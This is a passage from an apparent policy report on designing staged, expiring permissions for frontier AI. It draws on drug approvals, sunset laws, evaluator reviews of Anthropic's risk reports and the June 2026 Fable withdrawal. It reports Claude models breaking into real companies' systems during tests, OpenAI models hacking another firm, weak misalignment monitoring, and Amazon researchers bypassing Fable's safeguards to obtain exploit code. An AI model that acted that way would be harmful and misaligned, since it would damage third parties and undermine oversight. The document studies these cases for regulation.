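In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and required companies to report their progress every six months. Congress also gave the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug when its maker breaks its commitments, Medical Xpress (2024) reported. Starting the trial before approval matters because volunteers must accept that they may not get the new drug, and few will accept that once any doctor can prescribe it.

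The FDA used this power in March 2024, when it turned down odronextamab, a lymphoma drug made by Regeneron. Regeneron said the only obstacle was that enrolment in the confirmatory trials had not progressed far enough. It is not yet clear whether the law produces answers sooner, because it is less than four years old and conversion to full approval has lately taken about that long.

### When it pays to be late

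Drug companies' delays are not hard to explain. Suppose the email model from the earlier sections earns its developer π a month, and the developer puts the chance that the study will end the permission at q. If the study goes well, the next stage adds W a month. Leaving aside what the study costs, finishing it a month sooner is worth

(1 − q)W − qπ

to the developer. If q is 0.2, the present stage earns $1 million a month and the next would add $9 million, each month saved is worth $7 million, and the developer will hurry. After general release there is no next stage, so W is zero. If the model then earns $100 million a month, each month of delay is worth $20 million.

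A company with accelerated approval for a drug can already sell it to every patient the approval covers, so it has less incentive to finish the studies it promised. A company at the last stage of an AI permission is in the same position. At earlier stages, companies mostly collect the required evidence because they need it to advance. Slow harms such as lost skills have to be studied at the last stage, when that incentive is gone.

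The same thing can happen earlier if officials choose the first users badly. If stage one admits the fifty richest banks, the developer may already be earning most of what it will ever earn from the product, so W is small from the start.

### Four ways to enforce the promise

The new FDA power is the easiest to apply to AI. Before a stage opens, the developer would have to show that its study is under way, meaning that an independent evaluator has signed on, the comparison group has enrolled, and the first month of records has arrived. Without a definition like this, a developer could qualify by enrolling one customer. The requirement would cause delay, which would be hardest on small developers because they need revenue from a product to pay for studying it. Three months of preparation is also a long time given how fast models now change. But much of the preparation can happen during the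 laboratory tests, and a month of records from before the model arrives is useful anyway.

Capping the number of users until results arrive works by keeping W large. The cap must allow at least as many users as the study needs. For the savings adviser, detecting a doubling of fraud required about 235,000 people with access, so a cap of 50,000 would make the promised study impossible. Even a large enough cap keeps out people whom a good product would have helped, so it is easier to defend when the study takes months than when it takes five years. A cap doesn't work for an open-weight model because the developer can't count the copies.

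Officials can instead allow general release and narrow access automatically if the report is late. Suppose a late developer loses a share k of its users, and so the same share of its revenue. A developer that reports on time then keeps an expected (1 − q)π a month, and one that is late keeps (1 − k)π, so being late is more profitable only when k is smaller than q. Halving the number of users would therefore persuade a developer to report on time if it thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of losing the permission, but not if it thinks the chance is 80 per cent. To persuade every developer, officials have to keep cutting access, on a published timetable, until no users are left.

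Narrowing the permission punishes customers for the developer's lateness. A council that has dismissed its old security contractor can't easily go without the model, so officials may not carry out the threat. They can make it more credible by barring new customers first, which hurts nobody who relies on the product, and by requiring existing customers to keep a fallback. Some delays are nobody's fault, such as when too few people volunteer for a study. The permission could allow one extension for causes it lists, with somebody other than the developer deciding whether they apply. The report should count only if the study reached its planned size, or the deadline will encourage small, rushed studies.

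A monthly fee for lateness can be calculated in the same way as narrowing, with a fee of a quarter of revenue equivalent to k = 0.25. The fee lets customers keep using the product, but that leaves them exposed to whatever the study was meant to find. It also fails to get reports from the developers most likely to have bad news, since a developer that sees a 10 per cent chance of bad news will report, while one that sees a 60 per cent chance will pay. Officials should treat a second month's payment as a warning about the product.

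Money is more useful as a bond, which the developer deposits before access and should get back when it delivers a complete study, whatever the study finds. The bond only has to cover the cost of hiring someone else to finish the work, even if that is too little to deter the developer from defaulting. American coal companies have posted bonds on this principle since 1977, so that the state can restore mined land if they don't.

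Carpenter and Ezell describe how a drug company's need for future approvals keeps it well behaved, and AI developers want approval for something new every few months. A regulator could therefore, at almost no cost, also refuse to open a first stage for a developer's next model while a report on the last one is overdue, unless the new model fixes a fault the study found. Without such a rule, the study may lapse, as also happens in medicine. For example, the FDA changed the approved use of the drug ibrutinib in mantle cell lymphoma, and Cliff says such changes have left questions about the original use unanswered.

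### Keeping the records where somebody can check them

A bond can pay someone else to finish a study only if that person can get the records. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default, which is long enough for a daily safety check, but a regulator who reads the results after a year would find eleven months missing. The permission should set how long records must be kept and require a copy, or at least a tamper-proof log, to be held outside the developer's control. Much of the email model's data would be customers' private mail, so the mail could stay on the customers' own computers, with only counts and flagged messages leaving them.

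A developer searching in good faith can also miss relevant records, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows. During tests of hacking ability, Claude models had broken into real companies' systems because a configuration error connected a supposedly sealed simulation to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of such tests and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, because it had to assemble records for the evaluators at METR, it found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. No outsider had yet read those records. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

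The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the same model, METR based some of its confidence on several weeks of public use without a major incident. The January break-in happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict that. But the strength of this kind of evidence depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for incidents, and Anthropic's first search, kept quick to allow early disclosure, missed a break-in that was already about six months old.

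Checking a count is hard when the event is rare. Suppose an auditor checks whether the email developer's software misses leaks by reading 10,000 sessions that the software passed as clean. If 3 sessions per million contain a missed leak, the auditor has only about a 3 per cent chance of finding even one. The auditor would do better to plant leaks without telling the developer when. With a hundred planted leaks, the auditor could estimate the share that the software catches to within about ten percentage points.

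### What METR saw and the public did not

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues through eight numbered claims that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, or pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Some of these claims depend on the company's ability to catch and block bad behaviour. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR read the fuller internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

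Their best guess in October, like the company's, was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less weight on the safeguards, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which outsiders could not have discovered. The quality of monitoring matters for a permission because confidence based on the models' limited ability will not last as they improve, and the case for low risk will then depend more on monitoring.

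The terms of that review were poor because the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's document, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. It did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusion at its request. On 15 October, Anthropic announced better terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), giving a METR team access like an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six evaluators moved in and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

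METR's next reviews show that the public does not necessarily learn more when evaluators get better access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster the company was improving its models. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. A companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

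That dispute was partly about wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the main indicators implied 1.97. Both versions were defensible, but a regulator whose rule took effect at 2 would have concluded from the public one that Anthropic was clearly below the threshold. A permission should require the estimate and its range, and should specify in advance what happens when the range spans the threshold.

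### Who the checker answers to

Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, meaning that they hold no shares in the company they assess and don't depend on it for money or operations. METR took no payment for the autumn assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. The equivalent of two and a half people worked on it for eleven weeks and interviewed staff about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic still decides whether to grant access and can withdraw it.

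METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and acknowledged two weaknesses in the arrangement. A company could have dropped out without the public ever knowing, and METR could contest a redaction only in serious cases. It concluded that the field needs standards for what companies must disclose. A permission can fix the first weakness directly by ending a developer's access to users if it withdraws the evaluator's access.

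The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. Under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both helps to set the classified standard for powerful models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't need developers' money because they are allowed to take little outside work. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision. The federation accepts that another step adds time and cost.

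Such a centre would be independent of the developer but much less independent of the government. The National Security Agency belongs to the Defense Department, which also sponsors several of these centres, so an assessor from one of them would be checking part of the department that funds it. Its findings might also stay classified. This may still be the best arrangement available for a secret benchmark of hacking ability, and the officials who write the general rule could get clearance to read the results. An evaluator who is independent of both the developer and the government, and free to publish, would be better suited to questions about leaked mail or lost skills.

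Neither kind of checker can do much with a vague claim. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) worries that people are planning verification and audits before there is anything to verify. Companies do not make standard claims about risk that an outsider could prove false, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. She is right about the risk of escape, but her concern applies much less to the counts a permission can ask for. An outsider could prove a leak rate false if it comes with a definition, a number of sessions and a planted test.

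### What can be made public

Anthropic's stated reasons for withholding safety evidence are that criminals could use some of it and that some is commercially sensitive. The permission should treat these reasons separately because they call for different remedies.

Numbers rarely help criminals, so officials could publish figures for the email model on how many sessions ran, how many leaks the software found, how serious they were and what share of planted leaks it caught. A thief would learn almost nothing useful from a 70 per cent catch rate, but he could exploit the fact that the software never checks text inside images. That finding should go only to the regulator and the assessor until the developer has fixed the flaw. Security researchers already work this way, commonly giving a supplier about 90 days to repair a flaw before they describe it in public. Prompts that defeat a model's safeguards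 may need to stay secret for longer, because they can also work on other companies' models.

The share of leaks that the software catches is the figure a developer will most want to hide and the one readers most need, because it determines how much they can conclude from a run with no detected leaks. Publishing only raw counts would also discourage companies from looking for leaks, because a developer with good monitoring finds more of its own and so looks worse than one with bad monitoring.

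Commercial secrets are easier to protect in most permissions, since a rule about email leaks doesn't depend on how much computing power trained the model. The difficult cases are those where the secret is the evidence, as with the speed of a company's research. METR's contract with Anthropic offers a model for these cases. Anthropic could remove passages, but METR kept the right to disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the removed passages. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In 2025, for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, METR received both the redacted and the full versions to compare.

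A designer could also have the assessor certify that readers of only the public version would reach the same conclusions as readers of both versions. By METR's account, the August risk report would have failed that test on monitoring, even though its overall conclusion held up. If the developer and the assessor disagree about a redaction, a third party should settle the dispute within a fixed time, perhaps a month. Until then, the assessor should be free to say publicly that it disagrees.

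Users, as well as officials, need to hear about the results. Liu and colleagues want patients to be told clearly when a drug approved by the fast route turns out not to help them. On the first day, the email model's customers could likewise get a notice that the study is still running, with the date its results are due, and another if that date passes without results.

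## Setting expiry dates and reviews

The notice to the email model's customers gives the due date for the study's results. Whether anyone hurries to meet it depends on what will expire that day if nobody acts. A staged permission has three parts that can expire, with very different effects, but designers often write only that "the arrangement" expires after two years.

If the developer's permission expires, the 200 organisations in the first stage lose access to the model. If the restriction expires, the cap on users disappears and anyone may buy the model. If the law behind both expires, the cap disappears too, along with the duties to keep records, report leaks and deposit a bond.

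| What expires | What happens if nobody acts | Who needs evidence before the date |
|---|---|---|
| The permission | The 200 organisations stop using the model | The developer, to keep its customers |
| The restriction | Anyone may use the model | Officials, to keep the cap |
| The law | Anyone may use the model, and the developer may stop keeping records | Legislators who want to keep any rules at all |

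### How the default decides who needs evidence

Suppose the first stage has produced only 100,000 sessions, far fewer than planned, and officials still want to know whether the model leaks more than 3 times per million sessions.

If the cap expires unless officials can show that the model exceeds the limit of three leaks per million sessions, they need to see at least two leaks in 100,000 sessions. A model exactly at the limit would produce that many less than 4 per cent of the time. But a model that leaks 12 times per million sessions, four times the limit, has only about a one in three chance of producing two or more, so officials would probably have to release it to everyone.

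If the cap instead stays until the developer shows that the model is below the limit, even a model that never fails will not meet that condition, because 100,000 sessions without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 30 per million.

The burden of proof affects whether the developer has a reason to collect more data. If officials have to prove danger, the developer gains from a small stage because it produces less evidence, but if the developer has to prove safety, it has a reason to find the missing sessions. The developer runs the model and holds the logs, so it can usually produce the evidence more easily, and the cap should normally stay until it does. The exception is evidence that only officials can get, such as the result of a classified test, which the developer can't rebut because it isn't allowed to see it. In that case, if officials could reverse the harm,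 the cap should end unless they give their reasons by the expiry date.

Legislators can similarly tie a whole law to evidence. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) describes a conditional sunset, under which a law lapses unless an evaluation finds that it works. Legislators can decide in advance that a good result keeps the law in force, or they can still require a new vote. Either way, the law lapses if no evaluation is done, so its opponents can end it by denying the evaluator money or records. The sunset clause should therefore specify separately what happens after a bad result, an inconclusive result or no result.

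### Most of Israel's temporary laws expired

Many scholars have hoped that end dates would make legislators learn. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) acknowledged that temporary laws can have political downsides but thought legislators should make them the norm in certain policy areas. There was little evidence on how parliaments used them until Bar-Siman-Tov (2018) studied Israel's parliament, the Knesset, in *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance*.

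He counted the laws and closely studied how the Knesset wrote and used them. In a companion study in Hebrew, *שעתן היפה של הוראות השעה?*, Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019) explain the count and extend it to June 2018. They searched the national database of legislation for every law since 1949 with "temporary provision" in its title. Their method misses laws in which only some sections are temporary, so the true numbers are probably a little higher.

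Bar-Siman-Tov's summary, *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, reports that temporary laws made up 3.49 per cent of the laws passed by the first Knesset and 15.41 per cent of those passed by the nineteenth. Most of them expired, contrary to the common scholarly assumption that legislators nearly always renew such laws. But he concluded that the findings challenge the supposed link between temporary laws, experimentation and better regulation.

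The companion study helps explain how laws can expire without anyone learning from them. It lists failings that include no mechanism for evaluation, repeated extensions, and extensions decided without proper information. Many temporary laws also dealt with a single event or filled a gap until the Knesset could pass something permanent. These laws would probably end on time whether or not anybody studied them, so the high rate of expiry is little evidence of what happens to a disputed restriction.

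*The political turmoil* (Kotler Hadari, 2020) describes a disputed temporary measure that let Israeli security guards take their work firearms home. The public security minister could extend it alone and did so repeatedly for five years, while campaigners complained that nobody was collecting data on its effects. Bar-Siman-Tov told Kotler Hadari that Knesset members sometimes received data on the morning of the debate. He wants every temporary law to say who will review its effects and report to the Knesset, and he wants the Knesset to keep the power to extend it.

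### American states and the threat of expiry

American states have used expiry dates mostly to make agencies justify their existence. In Texas, an agency due for review first evaluates itself. Staff of the state's Sunset Advisory Commission then analyse the agency's performance and costs and whether the state still needs it, and the commission holds public hearings, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026).

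Quandt and Jones (2026), in *An Iridescent Sunset*, provide the data behind their 2025 article on whether sunset laws helped state economies between 1963 and 2022. They compared growth in states that had adopted one with growth in those that had not. For single states such as Tennessee, they used a weighted blend of other states to estimate what would have happened without the law. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt reports that real income per head rose by about 27 per cent, or roughly $9,000, within ten years of adoption.

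That figure is very hard to believe. It would require an extra 2.4 per cent of growth every year for ten years, more than doubling the normal American rate of about 2 per cent, and reviewing agencies and closing a few of them could hardly achieve that. The comparison is also weak. By one count that Underhill and Ayres cite, 36 states had adopted sunset reviews by 1982, which left few states to compare them with. Some groups of states showed smaller or even negative effects, and the average shrank meaningfully when Quandt and Jones dropped states without a good match.

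Quandt is also director of research at the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for these laws. The institute published *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* (2024) a year before the article appeared. The study may still be right, and other economists can check it because the data are public.

The pattern over time is more believable than the size of the effect. The gains came mainly in the first rounds of review and tapered off about five years after adoption. Quandt suggests that early reviews removed agencies of little value, and that the surviving agencies then learned to pass the reviews. Twelve states had given up sunset reviews by 1990, citing cost, lobbying and the small number of agencies that closed.

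Quandt also argues that expiry dates work only when the threat of expiry is credible. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* singles out Tennessee, where an agency's rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. Tennessee is only one state, and the results for New Hampshire and Utah, which also put end dates on rules, were inconclusive.

Developers' incentives give a better reason to believe the claim about credibility. As with cuts to a late developer's access, a developer gains by sending the study only if the results are less likely to end its permission than officials are to let the permission expire when no study arrives. If officials have renewed nine out of ten permissions without the promised study, only developers that see less than a 10 per cent chance of results that would end their permission will send one.

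### Does a temporary label make people accept more?

An end date can also make a restriction easier to pass. In a sample of 1,025 bills from the US Congress of 2007 to 2009, cited by Underhill and Ayres, 13 per cent of bills with a time limit passed, compared with 5 per cent of permanent ones, though the two kinds of bill may have differed in other ways. *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019) reports that in Israel, too, government bills with end dates passed more often than government bills in general.

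Underhill and Ayres tested whether an expiry clause itself changes support for a law. They had 1,639 American adults each read about a proposed law on drug overdoses or on health insurance for poor people. The law had no end date, expired after five years unless Congress renewed it, or expired after five years unless the health department certified that it had worked. Neither end date raised support overall. Both raised support for conservative proposals, mainly among liberals, but not for liberal ones. This difference may not hold up elsewhere, because the researchers made many comparisons and the groups of liberals and conservatives were too small for firm conclusions.

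Once a measure is in force, people become more willing to keep it. *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2016 survey of 1,206 Jewish Israelis on whether interrogators should be allowed to use physical force on terrorism suspects. Support was 59 per cent among those told the policy would be new and 75 per cent among those told it was already in place. It made little difference whether they were told it had been in place for six months or five years.

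Calling a new measure temporary didn't increase support for it when people saw only one proposal. In a later experiment, people could reject the measure, approve it permanently or approve it for one of three limited periods. About 44 per cent chose a limited period, 39 per cent rejected it and 18 per cent approved it permanently. A temporary measure therefore attracts people as a compromise, and once it is in force, more people are willing to keep it.

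Motsenok and colleagues warn that legislators may behave differently from the public and that the experiments covered only one policy. People told that a measure already existed may also have assumed, without being told so, that it worked. Officials could make the same assumption about a small deployment stage that has run for a year without a scandal, because the product will feel normal by then.

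A cap that has lasted three years can seem as normal as the product does, and officials may keep it because removing it would feel risky.

### When a review comes too early

A review clause avoids a sudden lapse, but it works only if somebody carries out the review and it leads to a decision. European Union laws often contain such clauses, and Weber (2017), in *EU Review Clauses in Need of Review?*, analysed them as part of the Union's effort to improve its lawmaking. The European Court of Auditors examined reviews by four departments of the European Commission between 2013 and 2016. It found that full evaluations were generally well managed but that other kinds of review had weaknesses. The Union had no common definitions or drafting guidelines for these clauses, so "review" could mean very different amounts of work in two laws.

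In *Case studies on the impact of ex-post legislative evaluations in Dutch healthcare*, Knap, Legemaate and Friele (2024) followed three reviews to see what they changed. The laws themselves required all three reviews, and independent researchers carried them out.

| Dutch law | When the review took place | What it led to |
|---|---|---|
| Youth Act, which moved youth care to local councils | Earlier than planned, at parliament's request | No firm conclusions about whether the law worked, and no change to its text |
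| Act on quality, complaints and disputes in healthcare | After five years, as planned | Well-founded conclusions and changes to the law |
| Embryo Act | Later than planned, and for the third time | Changes to the law |

The early review was still useful, because a new minister used it to set policy. But councils and care providers were still adjusting to the Youth Act, so the researchers could describe the change but not its results. Three cases can't prove that timing made the difference, and the Youth Act was the most turbulent of the three. Knap and Friele's institute had also worked on some of these reviews. Even so, a designer should expect the same finding, since no reviewer can report effects that haven't happened yet.

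In the Dutch system, a standing committee also chooses who does the work. It invites research groups to apply, has independent reviewers assess the proposals and selects the best. The minister must then respond in writing, stating which recommendations the government accepts.

### Working out the dates

The designer can calculate how long a permission should last by adding up the time needed for each step, up to and including the decision. In the security model's trial, the 1,200 councils joined in four waves, three months apart, so the comparison ends in month 9, when the last wave joins. A flaw counts as slow to repair only after a month, so the last records arrive in month 10. The evaluator then needs two months to analyse them, an outside assessor needs one to check the work, and officials need two to decide. The permission should therefore last 15 months.

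If the permission lasted 12 months, officials would have to decide whether to renew it just as the evaluator finished, before anybody had checked the analysis, and they would probably renew it out of habit. If it lasted 36 months, the evaluator's answer would go unused for nearly two years, in a field where developers replace their models within months.

Harms that take longer to appear need their own date. If researchers must follow staff for two years to find out whether they lose skills, the permission can have one date at 15 months for the question about repairs and a review at 30 months for the question about skills. A single date would delay the answer about repairs or come before the skills study is finished.

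The law has to last much longer than a permission. If legislators want results from three 15-month permissions that start six months apart, the third ends in month 27. If an evaluator then takes six months to compare all three and the legislature takes a year to debate and vote, the law needs to last 45 months. With a two-year limit, legislators would have to start debating in month 12, three months before the first permission ended.

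Short permissions can also discourage investment. Underhill and Ayres note that tax credits with end dates may discourage the long investments that renewable energy needs. Similarly, a hospital won't retrain its staff around a model that may disappear in 15 months. It will use the model less, so the stage will produce less evidence. The permission could give existing customers six months to wind down after it ends, unless officials withdraw it because of harm.

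Renewing a permission should require a decision, with officials publishing a statement that they would grant it today on current evidence. This makes them treat the permission as new instead of asking whether anything has gone wrong. Motsenok and colleagues suggest requiring a larger majority to extend measures that restrict rights. That is sensible for interrogation measures but not for safety rules, because a minority of legislators could then end a rule that had worked.

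Sometimes officials will have to renew a permission without the evidence, perhaps because too few councils took part. Its terms could make each such renewal half as long as the period before it. A 15-month permission would then run for another 7.5 months, then 3.75, and so on, and the total would never reach 30 months. Without such a limit, a permission could continue for years while the required studies are still missing, as some accelerated drug approvals have.

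The designer should name the evaluator before the stage opens, set aside the money, and require the report at least two months before the expiry date. In *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, Manns (2025) proposes that inspectors general, the watchdogs inside American agencies, routinely compare a rule's actual costs and benefits with the predicted ones. He suggests a pilot first to find out how well they do it. Inspectors general already exist, so using them would be cheaper than creating a new body, but few of them are likely to know how to test an AI model. The Dutch method of choosing among research groups would suit technical questions better.

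The evaluator also needs a baseline, a measurement taken before the stage opens. For the product, this could include how often employees already misdirect confidential mail. Designers are more likely to forget a baseline for the restriction. To judge whether a cap is worth keeping, officials need to know what the people it keeps out lose. The developer's logs contain nothing about them, so without separate records the only evidence of those losses will be the developer's complaints. Officials should therefore record every organisation that applies and has to wait, and each quarter ask a sample of them what they use instead and what they can't do.

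Expiry dates should be staggered. If 40 permissions end in the same month and three teams of officials each need a month per review, the last review will finish about 13 months late. Spreading the dates over 14 months would give each team one review at a time.

### If nobody acts in time

A safety rule can lapse even when most people want to keep it, because legislators are busy or deadlocked. In 1994, Congress banned assault weapons for ten years and ordered a study of the ban's effect on crime. The ban expired in 2004, and attempts to bring it back failed. In 2015, parts of the Patriot Act, a US surveillance law, expired, and Congress restored most of them within days.

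A gap of a few days would do limited damage with a hosted model, because once the cap was restored, officials could make the developer stop serving the customers it had added in the meantime. But if the cap was the only thing preventing the release of an open-weight model, the developer could lawfully publish the weights on the first day of the gap, and restoring the cap would not undo the release.

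If the expiry date passes without a decision, the cap and the duty to keep records automatically continue for 90 days, which is long enough for a legislature to return from its summer break and vote. The developer's permission continues only if the developer has delivered complete records. Otherwise it ends on the original date, so a developer can't gain time by withholding data. No new customers may join during the extension.

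Quandt advises against automatic extensions because legislators come to rely on them. Israel's experience supports the warning. During the pandemic, the Knesset let the security service track people's phones for 21 days, and the measure was still in force months later. The law should therefore allow only one automatic extension, and officials should not be able to add another. Legislators may still treat the end of the extension as the real deadline, but this would delay their decision by at most 90 days.

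A restriction against a reversible harm can end when the 90 days run out. The ban on publishing weights should have a review date instead of an expiry date, and the legislature should be required to debate and vote on the evaluator's report. The ban could outlast its purpose, so each review should begin by checking whether people can already download a model of similar ability from somebody else.

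## Judging the arrangements that now govern frontier AI

By December 2026, no government had built a staged permission for frontier AI with all of these parts. The United States had a voluntary review of new models, and the administration had twice intervened directly in a release. California had a disclosure law. Developers decided for themselves what to do with models they had not released. Any of these arrangements could still produce evidence for later rules, and the design steps can serve as a checklist for judging how much.

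The table applies that checklist to five arrangements. "Not public" means that officials may have settled the point without telling outsiders.

| | Executive Order 14409 | June withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 preview | California's SB 53 | Models kept inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated question | Does the model have advanced hacking ability? | None | Do safeguards stop misuse and spare normal work? | None | Up to the company |
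| Adequate size | Probably, for hacking ability | Yes, for one reported technique | For normal work, not for misuse | Covers ordinary use | For some faults |
| Comparison | Not public | Other models, tested by Anthropic | None announced | None | Up to the company |
| Binding data duty | No | Only what Anthropic agreed to | No | Yes | Risk summaries, in California |
| Independent check | None required | Federal testers | Federal testers | None required | By invitation |
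| Publication | No | Mainly Anthropic's account | Mainly OpenAI's account | Yes, with redactions | Little |
| Expiry or review | None | None | None announced | Yearly review of definitions | Up to the company |
| Rule for the next stage | Not public | None | Release if no concerns arose | No stages | Up to the company |

### Thirty days for the government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and may work with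 officials to choose "trusted partners" that get it early.

The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order does not set how long the partners' stage lasts or what result would end it. An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm.

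Thirty days is probably long enough for the reviewers to answer their question, because testers can repeat a simulated attack many times in a month. But the order does not specify what officials hope to learn from the partners or set criteria for choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

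Such criteria could also make the stage more informative. Elsewhere the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the places that need better defences. If a fifth of the partners were organisations like these, officials would find out whether a hospital with one computer technician can repair the flaws that a model finds, which they can't learn from a large bank with its own security team.

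Developers do not have to take part, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer that gets no answer from officials can't sue under it to get one.

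The rest depends on a framework that the public has not seen. A White House official said the agencies had finished it on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials discussed it on 4 August with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Companies that were not invited did not know what it contained, and outsiders did not know whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

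*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups has asked for the framework to be published, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text in August and sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but in early November the White House cyber office declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

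Protect Democracy describes the framework as covering models whose developers do not release their code. If that is right, the framework leaves out open-weight models, the only ones that officials cannot withdraw after release.

### The administration's reasons

The administration had serious grounds for acting before it had a finished procedure. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) pointed out that advanced models can find unknown flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex attacks with little human help. In July, weeks after the order, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, concedes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the June action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might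 have done the same.

Much of the order concerns cyber defence. It tells agencies to protect federal networks and to set up a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and distribute fixes. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that, after the June withdrawal, an official told Axios that Fable should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within weeks. Giving defenders a head start is a sound reason for a limited stage, even if officials learn nothing from it.

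It also suggests a rule for ending the stage. Suppose a model finds 400 critical flaws in software that federal agencies and hospitals use. Officials could limit the model to trusted partners until suppliers have repaired 90 per cent of them, and publish a weekly count of unrepaired flaws without identifying any. If repairs stopped at 70 per cent, everyone could see that waiting no longer helped and that officials needed to press the suppliers.

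Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because publishing it would help attackers and let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. But the order classifies the benchmark, not the framework. Officials could publish how many models they reviewed, how long each review took and how they choose partners without helping attackers. Forlini could not establish whether the White House was keeping the framework private for security, to avoid outside comment or for some other reason.

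Secrecy has also spread to work that used to be public. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which later tested Sol, had published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including their security weaknesses. In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. In a letter to the White House on 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd supported the NSA's role in testing but asked that CAISI be able to publish its research as far as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). That division seems right, because the NSA could keep its attack methods secret while CAISI published results about safeguards, false alarms and ordinary errors.

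### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later it received the government's order to cut off foreign nationals' access. The letter did not describe the danger specifically, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and officials had described the evidence only verbally.

The evidence was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, reported that the White House was worried about China gaining access to Mythos 5.

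Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. If the result holds, attackers could get from other models everything the withdrawal kept from them. Officials could have run this comparison before issuing the order.

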